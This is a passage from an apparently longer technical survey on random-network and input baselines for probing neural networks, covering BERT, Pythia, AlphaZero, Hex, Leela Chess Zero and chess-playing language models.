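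The 2025 paper's counterpart to the salmon is a BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and looked for correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p < 0.05, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would make the correlations non-significant, as it did for the salmon.

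The analogy is limited because an untrained network, unlike a dead brain that carries no information about photographs, computes its activations from the sentence. A probe can therefore beat chance without any statistical error. In such cases, the useful comparison is with probe scores on other untrained networks.

### The test

The researcher makes B randomized copies of the network and repeats the whole analysis on each, fitting a new probe every time. The p-value is

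p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

The null hypothesis is that the trained network is another draw from the same distribution as the copies. If so, it is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, and its chance of ranking in the top k is at most k/(B + 1). The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network, which keeps p from being zero.

Suppose a probe scores 0.84 on a trained network and lower on each of 20 reinitialized copies. Then p = 1/21, or 0.048, the smallest value that 20 copies allow. If one copy had reached 0.84, p would have been 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 even if four copies match or beat the trained network.

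This floor matters when a researcher tests many layers or concepts. BERT's base version has 12 layers. The simplest correction for 12 tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold of 0.05 by 12, and no result can meet the new threshold with fewer than 239 copies. Testing a domain vocabulary of 50 concepts would require 999. The researcher can use fewer copies by recording only each copy's best score over all layers and comparing the trained network's best score with those.

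Getting the smallest possible p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) compared probes on five text representations with probes on 200 shuffles of the labels. The probes' scores differed, but all five representations got the same p-value of 0.00498, or 1/201, the smallest possible with 200 shuffles.

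### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

The first experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the sentiment analysis with 1,000 sentences. For each layer of a trained BERT, the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and fitted a linear probe, then did the same for 100 reinitialized copies. Probes on every trained layer did far better than guessing, but none was distinguishable from those on the copies. Results for the later layers showed a rising trend relative to the copies.

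The copies probably did well because a randomly initialized BERT still gives each word its own vector. The average over a sentence is then roughly a random mixture of its word counts, from which a probe can learn that "awful" indicates negative sentiment. The experiment also had limited power to detect a difference. Each probe had 768 weights to fit and only 900 training sentences, so the scores were probably noisy, and averaging may have obscured information BERT had extracted from word order.

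The second experiment used part-of-speech tags for the individual words of 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers were significantly more accurate than the 100 reinitialized copies. They beat the copies by much less than they beat always guessing the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

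The third dead-salmon experiment revisits *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, in which Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted linear probes to the activations for 39,585 place names. The probes predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 in the Llama-2 models, and Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model". The third experiment used the same place names with Pythia-160M, the smallest model they had tried. This time the 100 copies kept the trained embeddings, and only the transformer blocks above them were random.

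The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly but clearly better than the random ones, and in the final layers the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the copies' scores. Still, most of what a probe can decode about location was present before the first block.

This result should not be extended to larger models. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) probed two such models on the same data. He compared each with its own input embeddings, averaged over the pieces of each name, and with Word2Vec, which gives each word a fixed vector based on the words it occurs with.

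| Predictor | R², latitude | R², longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B, input embeddings | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained layer | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B, input embeddings | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained layer | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average coordinates of the true country | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The input embeddings of Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B are about equally good, but the layers above them remove about half of the remaining error in Pythia-2.8B and 70 to 74 percent in Llama-2-7B. So the small gain in Pythia-160M may reflect that model's size more than a general property of language models.

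The gain could come entirely from information about which country each place is in. In the last row of the table, a predictor that is given only a place's country and outputs that country's average coordinates beats every model. Gurnee and Tegmark saw this possibility. If a network has a separate direction for each country, a probe can multiply each one by that country's latitude and add them up. The network would then represent only country membership, and the probe would supply the coordinates.

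To check, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For Llama-2-7B, the share of other places that the probe put closer to the target's true location than it put the target itself rose from 7 to 17 percent. Chance is 50 percent. They took this as weak evidence that the model represents space. Barenholtz left out whole continents, and predictions from every representation were then worse than guessing the continent's average coordinates. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.20 for Pythia-2.8B. The trained layers do improve predictions, but mostly by placing names in the right country.

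### What to randomize

The first two experiments reinitialized BERT, while the third left Pythia's embeddings alone. These are different null hypotheses, and there are others.

| What changes | What survives | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, drawn afresh | The architecture and the identity of each word | Did training make the concept easier to decode? |
| All weights, shuffled within each matrix | Also the sizes of the trained weights | Does the arrangement of the weights matter, beyond their sizes? |
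| Only the blocks above the embeddings | Also what the embeddings learned | Did training the upper layers add anything? |
| The amount of training (an earlier checkpoint) | Everything learned up to then | Did later training add anything? |
| The axes of the activations, by a random rotation | Everything a linear probe can decode | Does the concept line up with single units? |

The choice of baseline can change whether training appears to help. Pythia's trained embeddings already encode which place names occur in similar contexts. With freshly randomized embeddings, the vectors for Lyon and Marseille would be no more alike than any other two, so the baseline R² would presumably fall well below 0.38, and much more of a trained layer's score would be attributed to training. If the baseline is instead the trained embeddings themselves, at 0.45, less of the score is attributed to training the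 blocks. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the random blocks at 0.38 but do worse than the embeddings.

Fresh and shuffled weights can also give different results. Each transformer block adds its output to its input, so a block with very small weights passes the embeddings on almost unchanged. Trained weights are often larger than fresh ones, so a copy with shuffled weights may scramble its input more than a fresh copy and be an easier baseline to beat. Researchers have used shuffled weights as a baseline for the protein model ESM-2 and other models.

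Earlier checkpoints do not fit the p-value formula well because checkpoints from one training run are not independent draws, so 100 of them are not equivalent to 100 random copies. Checkpoints are better for showing when a score rose than for testing whether the score is significant.

A random rotation can't serve as a baseline for an ordinary linear probe, because it leaves the probe's performance unchanged. It replaces the activations z with Qz, where Q is a matrix that preserves lengths and angles. A probe with weights Qw on the rotated activations makes the same predictions as one with weights w on the originals, because (Qw)·(Qz) = w·z. This holds even if training penalizes the length of w, since Qw has the same length. Every rotated copy would tie with the trained network, and p would be 1 whatever the network had learned. Rotation is informative when the claim is about single units,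 as in some studies of vision networks, because it spreads each unit's activity over many others.

An untrained network can pass the ordinary permutation test, which shuffles the labels, so passing it is no evidence of training. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) measured how similarly pairs of networks arrange words, and compared each score with the scores from 1,000 shuffles that swapped words only with others of equal length. Every pair scored higher than all 1,000 shuffles, including the pairs in which one network was an untrained vision transformer.

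### Earlier random encoders

Language researchers used untrained networks as baselines well before the dead-salmon paper. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, tested sentence encoders on ten linguistic tasks and included encoders with random weights on top of pretrained word vectors. In one task, the probe classified sentences by whether a noun or verb had been replaced with another. Averaged word vectors scored 54.2 percent, where chance is 50.

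| Encoder | Untrained | Trained on English–French translation |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, maximum over the sentence | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Recurrent network, last state only | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| Convolutional network | 61.4 | 66.1 |

Training added nothing to the first encoder's score and 4.7 points to the third's. If each encoder were compared with the other's untrained copy instead of its own, the first would appear to have gained 11.8 points and the third to have lost 7.2.

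Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that the baseline also depends on how much data the probe gets. With about 50,000 labelled sentences, an untrained recurrent network scored only 3 points below the best language model on part-of-speech tags and 8 points below it on 1,327 finer grammatical tags. With 1 percent of those sentences, the untrained network did worse than giving each word its most frequent tag, while the best language model dropped only 2 points on part-of-speech tags and 9 on the finer tags.

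They suspected that a probe trained on plenty of data memorizes combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. Probes identified neighbouring words better from the untrained network than from any trained one, which supports this explanation.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tried to get the best results they could from random encoders on ten sentence tasks, such as classifying opinions. Their best random encoders scored on average 1.7 points lower than InferSent, a trained encoder, and 0.4 points higher than SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. The comparison with SkipThought is not quite fair, because it used older word vectors.

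They also showed that a baseline needs as many dimensions as the network it is compared with. On a question-classification task, pooled word vectors with 300 dimensions scored 81.5 percent, and a random projection of the same vectors to 4,096 dimensions scored 88.8 percent. A random copy of the network always has the same number of dimensions as the original.

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) built a version of ELMo with only the upper layers randomized, an early example of this approach. Voita and Titov later measured the same model by description length.

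### Limits of the test

A gain can be statistically significant even when it is small. If the random copies' scores barely vary, a tiny gain can equal many standard deviations, as in the last layers of Pythia-160M. Researchers therefore have to report the gain and its share of the remaining error alongside the p-value. Because the test also involves only one trained network, it estimates how much random copies differ from each other but not how much a second training run would differ from the first.

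Comparing a network with fully reinitialized copies does not rule out every dead-salmon artefact, because a test at the 5 percent level still lets through up to one random network in twenty. Anyone who tests a long list of concepts without correcting for multiple tests will therefore report some that training did not make easier to decode. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* slightly overstates the protection when it says that no such artefact can remain.

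A null result is even harder to interpret. The concept may be so easy to decode from the words that training has little room to improve the score. Or the probe may reach the same score on the untrained network by different means, as it apparently did by using word identity on Hewitt and Liang's untrained encoder. Zhang and Bowman's results suggest repeating the test with less training data for the probe. The dead-salmon tagging experiment used 500 sentences, about as many as Zhang and Bowman's 1 percent sample, so the advantage of BERT's middle layers might shrink if the probes were trained on more sentences.

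Neither outcome shows whether the network uses the concept. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, treats decodability as an association, distinct from how the output changes when someone perturbs the decoded concept.

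## AlphaZero's chess concepts against the raw board and random targets

BERT and Pythia were trained on human-written text, so they could have learned human categories from it. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so if a probe decodes king safety from its activations, the concept did not come from human games. The probe may still score well because king safety can be decoded from the board itself, or because even a random network expands its input into many features. McGrath and colleagues have baselines for both possibilities.

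AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks, and each adds a correction to the activations it receives. The network uses the last block's output to compute a probability for every possible move and an estimate of the game's result. The study probed only the network, not the search routine that uses these outputs many times during play. Training took a million steps, and the researchers saved copies of the network along the way, including one before training began.

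### Concepts, probes and scores

A concept in this study is any function that assigns a number to a position. The researchers took 93 of them from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, under headings such as mobility, king safety, threats and total score, with separate values for each side and each phase of the game. They programmed another 116 themselves, including forks, pins, passed pawns and mate threats. Code computes all the labels, so they are plentiful and consistent. But the "king safety" labels follow the definition Stockfish's programmers chose, and a grandmaster might disagree with it.

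The positions came from 100,000 human games. After removing duplicates, the researchers drew 100,000 positions for training the probes and 30,000 each for validation and testing. For each yes-or-no concept, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left at least 50,363 training positions. They sampled positions rather than whole games, so a test position may come a few moves after a training position from the same game. This could slightly raise the scores of both the baselines and the trained network.

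For a numerical concept with value cₙ in position n, the probe minimizes

(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(Σᵢ|wᵢ| + |b|)

The first term is the average squared error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. The researchers used the validation set to choose λ from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01. Yes-or-no concepts use the same objective, except that a sigmoid function first turns the weighted sum into a probability, and λ is 0.01 or 0.1.

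The score for a numerical concept is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ the concept's average. For yes-or-no concepts it is the rescaled accuracy mentioned earlier, 2 × accuracy − 1.

The researchers fitted a separate probe for each combination of concept, block and saved copy of the network. Each concept has a *what-when-where plot*, with training step on one axis, depth on the other and the score shown by colour.

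### Three baselines

The random-target control replaces the concept with numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The score was zero at every depth and training step. No network could have scored higher, because the numbers were drawn independently of the positions. Without the penalty, however, a probe with 16,384 weights would fit about 16 percent of the variance of 100,000 random targets and then score about −0.2 on new positions. The zero score therefore shows that the penalty prevented this overfitting and that no test labels had leaked.

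The input baseline uses the same kind of probe on the raw board and appears in each plot as layer 0. In the 2021 version of the paper, McGrath and colleagues list only this baseline and the random targets as controls. They acknowledge that the input and a block differ in size, but the total sizes understate the mismatch. The input stacks the last eight positions, and the pieces on the current board account for only 768 of its 7,616 numbers. Almost all the concepts depend on the current board alone, so each block has about 21 activations for each of those 768 numbers.

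The first column of every plot is a random-network baseline because, as the published version of 2022 notes, the network at training step 0 has random weights. This network has the same architecture and number of activations (16,384) as the trained one, which makes it the fairer comparison. Each training run provides only one such network. The researchers repeated the probing on a second run and got matching plots, but two untrained networks are too few for the permutation test described above. The test is hardly necessary for a concept whose score rises from almost zero to 0.75.

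### How the concepts sorted

| Outcome | Examples | Weighted sum of the raw board? |
|---|---|---|
| High everywhere, including the raw input and the untrained network | piece counts, one side's material | yes |
| High only after training | difference in material between the sides | yes |
| High only after training | Stockfish's total score, mate threats | no |
| Highest in early blocks of the trained network, then falling | Stockfish's own terms for material, imbalance and threats | no |
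| Low everywhere | number of pawns on the colour of one's own bishop | no |

For many concepts, the score was low at layer 0 and at step 0, stayed low until about 32,000 steps, and then rose quickly. For Stockfish's total score, for example, r² was very low early in training, but from 64,000 steps onwards it exceeded 0.75 after ten blocks. If the baseline was close to zero, training removed about three quarters of the squared error.

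Some of the remaining error apparently arose because AlphaZero's activations contained information missing from the Stockfish scores used as labels. Among the most extreme errors, the probe was much more favourable to White than Stockfish was in 12 cases, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function need not account for such captures because its search will find them.

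In this study, a mate threat means that the opponent could give checkmate at once if it were their turn. The score for this concept kept rising throughout the network. AlphaZero's layers combine only neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop's long diagonal needs several blocks to cross the board. McGrath and colleagues take the mate-threat result as evidence that the network computes at least one move ahead without the search routine.

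### What the sparsity penalty does to the baselines

The difference in material is the odd entry in the table because the study found it decodable only after training. An unrestricted linear probe would get it exactly right from the raw board, since it is one side's material minus the other's and both are weighted sums of the input. McGrath and colleagues attribute the result to the sparsity of their probes.

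To compute one side's material from the board, a probe needs a weight of 1 on each of the 48 squares where a pawn can stand, and weights of 3, 3, 5 and 9 on all 64 squares for knights, bishops, rooks and queens. These weights add up to 1,328, so at λ = 0.003, the weakest penalty the researchers tried, they add 4.0 to the loss. One side's material starts at 39 points and falls during the game. If its standard deviation across positions is 10 points, a probe that always predicts the average has a mean squared error of 100, which is far larger than the 4.0 penalty for computing material exactly.

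To compute the difference in material exactly from the raw board, the probe needs weights for both sides' pieces, which add a penalty of 8.0. But the players usually have similar material. If the standard deviation of the difference is 2.5 points, always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of only 6.25. The penalty for the exact answer is larger than the error it removes, so the fitted probe will be inexact. If a single activation in a trained block holds the difference, a weight of about 1 is enough, and the penalty is 0.003.

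So a score that rises during training may mean that the network made a concept more compact, rather than linearly decodable for the first time. McGrath and colleagues interpret their plots using V-information, which in this case allows only linear probes with small weights. This is a legitimate thing to measure, but it supports a weaker claim than the plots suggest to someone who takes low scores at layer 0 to mean that a linear probe can't decode the concept from the board.

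The problem probably affects Stockfish's total score as well, since material is a large part of it. A linear probe with a much weaker penalty would recover at least that part from the raw board, and the gain from training would shrink, though it is hard to guess by how much. Mate threats are less vulnerable to this problem because they depend on how pieces interact, which no weighted sum of piece positions can capture.

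The penalty also affects comparisons with the untrained network. A random layer spreads each piece over many channels, so a probe may need many weights to recover the information. The objective as written also does not rescale the activations, so a probe can use smaller weights on a network with larger activations. Both effects could favour the trained network. Fitting the same concepts with a range of weaker penalties, separately for the input, the untrained network and the trained one, would show how much of the gain is due to the probe.

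A sparsity penalty can also hide concepts in a trained network. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that marks the square of an opposing queen whenever AlphaZero can capture it. The channel contains all the information, but a probe needs a weight on each of the 64 squares to read it, and the penalty may leave weights only on the squares where queens can most often be captured. They suspect this is why low-scoring concepts disproportionately involve pawns, which outnumber every other type of piece. Pawns on the colour of one's own bishop are also difficult because the probe must count those on light or dark squares depending on where the bishop stands. Low scores for such concepts are therefore poor evidence that AlphaZero lacks them.

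### Concepts that fade with depth

In well-trained networks, the scores for Stockfish's material, imbalance and threats peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply. (Imbalance compares the two sides' combinations of pieces, for example by giving a bonus for a pair of bishops.) McGrath and colleagues suggest that later blocks use the information and then discard it, or re-encode it in a nonlinear form. With sparse probes, the drop could also mean that later blocks spread the information over more activations.

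They have some independent evidence that AlphaZero discards imbalance. They fitted a model that predicts the network's own estimate of the result from six Stockfish terms:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

At step 0, no concept's weight differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space did by 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became important from about 32,000, around when the probe scores for these concepts jumped. Imbalance briefly received a small weight at 32,000 steps and then returned to roughly zero, which fits its absence from the last block. But the 2021 version reports that imbalance's probe score fell with depth at all points in training, and if the decline was already present at the start, it would be due to depth alone.

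### Hex: shuffling the board instead of the labels

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style player of Hex, a game in which two players fill cells on a board and each tries to connect two opposite edges. Their concepts were nine patterns from guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other and stay connected. For each pattern, they generated about 2,500 boards with and without it. They scattered the pattern's pieces at random on the boards without it, so a probe could not succeed by counting pieces.

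They took the term selectivity from Hewitt and Liang but constructed the baseline differently. They kept the labels and rearranged the board's cells at random, using the same rearrangement for every board, whereas Hewitt and Liang assigned random labels. The shuffled boards contain the same information as the originals but make no sense as Hex. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real boards minus its accuracy on the shuffled ones.

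This comparison is close to a random-network baseline. The network's first layer multiplies the board x by a matrix W, and nothing in its design specifies which cells are neighbours. Shuffling the cells replaces x with Px, where P is a permutation, and W(Px) = (WP)x. If the entries of W are independent random draws, WP has the same distribution as W, so an untrained network will on average do equally well on both kinds of board. Its expected selectivity is zero, so a clearly positive value must come from training. The argument would fail for the chess version of AlphaZero, whose layers are built to process adjacent squares together.

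The two baselines can still give different gains. A trained network may lose information about boards that look nothing like Hex, even where an untrained network would have kept it. The shuffled score would then be too low and the selectivity too high. Selectivity also doesn't measure how well a concept can be decoded from the raw board, because a linear probe on the raw board can permute its weights along with the cells and will score the same on real and shuffled boards.

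Selectivity was high for patterns already connected to the edges, where completing the pattern wins the game, and slightly lower for patterns in isolation. It was low for the two patterns involving ladders, in which one player chases the other along an edge. Judged by accuracy alone, ladders would have ranked among the best-learned concepts, but probes detected them easily on shuffled boards too. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the task is easy because there are few ways to place a ladder.

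The study also tested whether the player uses the patterns. For each pattern, it used 100 boards in which the opponent attacks and only the correct reply avoids defeat. By the end of training, the player could pass these tests for all seven patterns that help to connect pieces. The other two patterns mark cells that are pointless to fill, and the player filled one in about a quarter of those tests. This doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to recognize the patterns, since its reward depends on whether it wins, not how quickly.

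Performance on these tests began to improve before probe accuracy did, so the probe score is a late indicator, as it was in Wang and colleagues' results on Pythia. Lovering and colleagues think the search routine finds the right moves first and the network then learns to imitate it. They did not intervene on the activations, so they showed only a correlation between what the probes decode and what the player does.

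### Looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) probed for the move a player will make after the opponent's next reply, a more specific target than a Stockfish term. They used the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

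They started from 900,000 puzzles with a single winning line and kept 22,500. These were puzzles that Leela solves and a much smaller network does not, and in which the opponent's reply is fairly obvious. The probe receives the target square t₁ of the player's first move and gives every square y a score

h_yᵀ UᵀV h_t₁ + c

where h_y stands for the activations on square y, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. The square with the highest score is the predicted target of the player's next move, the third in the line.

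The probe after layer 12 was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialized copy of Leela. Training raised the probe's accuracy by 77 points and cut its error rate by 91 percent.

The random copy does better than guessing among 64 squares, which would give 1.6 percent. Leela's input includes a code for each square that lists which other squares a piece could reach from it. Random layers probably preserve enough of this information for a probe to learn where third moves tend to land relative to first moves.

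The control rules out the possibility that the probe computes the move from scratch, but it doesn't quite rule out that trained activations describe attacks and weak squares so well that a probe can identify the third move even if Leela hasn't. The interventions by Jenner and colleagues are better evidence against this. They changed each position slightly so that the winning move no longer worked, then copied activations from the changed position into the original one square at a time. At layer 10, doing this on the third move's target square cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

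The 92 percent applies to a filtered set of puzzles. In 83 percent of them, up from 47 percent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically because the player has sacrificed a piece there. Results were weaker on the other puzzles. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, a 2025 follow-up, also found that look-ahead varies greatly with the position, though in some cases the network processed information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

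A decoded future move may not determine the network's output, even if it passes the random-network test and affects that output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela favours the winning move but the final output is a different move. The later moves of the winning line were still decodable, and interfering with their representations still lowered the winning move's probability. In 97 percent of these puzzles, Leela estimated a better result after the winning move than after the move it chose. Most of the winning lines involve a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favour safe play. Steering the activations away from that preference led Leela to solve 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

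### A chess transformer without baselines

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. It reads a text description of the board and a candidate move. The concepts were six strategic themes from a standard test collection of 1,500 positions. The researchers also had experts label 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that starts with the back-rank pieces in random order, so memorized openings don't help.

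They probed the network with concept vectors, logistic regression, and a small neural network that takes all the activations in a layer as input. A *concept vector* is a sparse direction along which positions with the concept should score higher than positions without it. The table gives accuracies in percent for concept vectors and logistic regression, trained on standard chess and tested on either standard chess or Chess960.

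| Concept | Concept vector, standard | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawn | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawn | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Center control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
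| Pawn play in the center | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

The neural-network probes did worse, with 57 to 67 percent on standard chess. In the figures Lomasov and colleagues report, the loss on Chess960 ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points over all six concepts and three probes and averages 7.6, though they describe it as 10 to 20 percent. They conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns rather than understanding. Each concept has only 40 Chess960 positions, so an accuracy of 72 percent has a standard error of 7 points. Accuracy fell in every case, so the effect is probably real, but the differences between concepts mean little.

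The study reports no input baseline, random-network baseline or shuffled-label control, so we can't tell how much of the 85 percent accuracy is due to training. Accuracy for the concept vectors was highest in layers 2 to 5, at around 80 to 85 percent, and fell to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15. The researchers interpret this as a shift from human-like processing in the early layers to alien processing in the late ones. But the early layers are also closest to the input, so a concept that is easy to decode from the input alone would show the same pattern.

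The researchers recorded activations when the network's input included both the board and the move it would go on to choose, so the input may reveal more about a concept than the board alone. If a test position is about advancing a queenside pawn, a strong player will often advance one, and that move alone almost identifies the concept. A proper input baseline would therefore be a simple classifier that receives both the board and the chosen move.

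Interpreting the Chess960 result requires the same classifier. A probe fitted to standard positions may depend on typical piece placements that are rarer in Chess960, and its accuracy would then fall regardless of what the network had learned. If the accuracy of a classifier on the raw board and move also fell by 7 or 8 points, the loss would reflect the change in positions rather than a failure of the network to generalize. Probes trained only on Chess960 did even worse for some concepts, which the researchers found counterintuitive, but those probes had only 240 training positions.

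## Chess language models that see only the moves

AlphaZero receives the board as input, so a probe can locate the pieces even if the network has learned nothing from training. A language model trained on game records receives only the moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two such models to predict the next character in games written in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". "Nf3" gives the square where a knight has landed but not the square it left. To work out that g1 is now empty, a network has to track where both knights are and which one could reach f3.

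The network must therefore compute the board position, which AlphaZero receives as input. A linear probe on the raw text couldn't compute the position, because the twentieth character belongs to different moves in different games, and the effect of a move depends on earlier ones. This setting is a harder test because a network can't pass just by carrying its input forward.

Karvonen trained the two transformers on 16 million human games from Lichess, without giving them the rules. The smaller model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Both have 512 activations per layer for each character. The smaller model makes legal moves 99.6 percent of the time and the larger one 99.8 percent. The larger one scored 64 percent against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, which plays at roughly 1300 on the Elo scale, where stronger players have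 higher ratings. Memorized games can't explain this, because by the tenth turn, all 100 games in a random sample had reached move sequences that weren't in the training data.

### Which piece is on which square

For each of the 64 squares, a linear probe predicts one of 13 labels: empty, or one of six piece types belonging to either the player to move or the opponent. Karvonen fitted the probes on 10,000 games that the networks had not seen, tested them on another 10,000, and did the same with randomly initialized copies of both networks. A second set of probes classified players as weak or strong. The table gives the percent accuracy at each network's best layer.

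| Concept | Layers | Trained | Random | Share of remaining error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece on each square | 8 | 99.1 | 75.0 | 96% |
| Piece on each square | 16 | 99.6 | 74.7 | 98% |
| Weak or strong player | 8 | 88.6 | 70.2 | 62% |
| Weak or strong player | 16 | 90.5 | 69.3 | 69% |

The probes get about 16 of the 64 squares wrong per position with the random 16-layer network, compared with one square wrong in every four positions with the trained one. Karvonen called the random network a sanity check in the January 2024 post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, but the result also shows that the probes get about three quarters of the squares right even when the network is untrained.

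Empty squares account for most of that 75 percent. Half the board is empty at the start of a game, and every capture empties another square. When 24 pieces are left, a probe that always answers "empty" is right 62.5 percent of the time. Each square also has its own probe, which can learn what usually stands there. The random network probably helps a little in estimating how far the game has progressed, since its activations depend on how much text has gone before. They may also show whether a player has castled, since the notation uses the letter O only for castling.

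Karvonen's F1 scores for each piece type fit this explanation. On the random 16-layer network, the score is 0.82 for empty squares, 0.60 to 0.67 for kings, rooks and pawns, about 0.57 for queens, and 0.47 to 0.50 for knights and bishops. Knights and bishops tend to leave their starting squares early and can end up almost anywhere, so guessing from where a piece usually stands works worst for them. On the trained network, every score is at least 0.98. Empty squares therefore do not explain the gain, which for some pieces is larger than the overall accuracy suggests.

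Empty squares can also inflate probe accuracy on a trained network. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) probed 24 chess language models, some trained on Karvonen's games. In a model trained on 500,000 random games, the probes classified 84 percent of all squares correctly, but only 60 percent of the squares that held a piece or were predicted to hold one. As pieces left the board, the probes got worse at locating the remaining ones, but their overall accuracy stayed high.

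A simple rule may be a harder baseline than a random network. It would assign to each square the last piece to arrive there in the text, or the original piece if none has arrived. The rule fails only when that piece has moved away or an opponent has captured it en passant. Karvonen did not test such a rule, but the trained 16-layer model's score is so close to perfect that the conclusion hardly depends on the baseline. Even if the rule got 90 percent of squares right, the model would still remove 96 percent of the remaining error.

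### How strong the players are

Player strength is a different kind of concept because the moves don't fully determine it. The ratings come from Lichess, and a model could use them only by inferring them from the style of play. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. The probe's average error was 150 points on the trained model and 215 on a random one.

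Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so a probe can achieve a small error by guessing the average rating for everyone. If ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 270 points, for example, that guess would be off by 215 points on average, which matches the random network's error. The narrow range also limits how well the trained model can do, since a player rated 1700 and one rated 1900 often play alike. Training removed only 30 percent of the random network's error.

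Karvonen therefore dropped the middle of the range and had the probe separate players below 1550 from players above 2050, which produced the accuracies in the table. The 69 percent share for the larger model could be too low or too high. It could be too low because weak players sometimes play like strong ones, so no probe could reach 100 percent accuracy. If the best possible accuracy were 95 percent, the share would be 82 percent.

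It may be too high because the random network could be an easy baseline. Weak and strong players choose different openings, and a classifier that counts short strings of moves, like those Garg fitted to chatbot conversations, could detect this without a language model. Weak players also probably outnumber strong ones, since the average rating in the data is 1690, much closer to 1550 than to 2050. Unless Karvonen balanced the groups, part of the 69 to 70 percent on the random networks may come from guessing "weak".

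The skill probes on random networks also became more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen calls peculiar and leaves unexplained. Each random layer may mix information from earlier characters and combine it nonlinearly, giving the probe more combinations of moves to use in deeper layers. This mixing may preserve enough information to detect skill, which affects moves throughout the game, but it tends to destroy the exact details needed to determine what is on a particular square. Linear probes for the board in a random Othello network do get slightly worse with depth, as this explanation would predict. But chance differences between random networks could also produce a trend, and several would have to be tested to rule that out.

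A fair comparison should use the random network's best layer, as Karvonen's table does. Comparing both networks at the same early layer would have made the baseline for skill too easy to beat.

### Deleting a piece

None of these comparisons shows that the model uses the board to choose its moves. To test this, Karvonen edited the activations in 5,000 positions. In each position, Karvonen took a piece the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations in several layers. The text stayed the same, so the game record still implied that the piece was there. The edited model then produced five moves, and Karvonen checked whether each was legal with the piece on the board and whether it was legal with the piece removed.

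| Model | Edit | Legal if the piece is there | Legal if the piece is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | none | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | none | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

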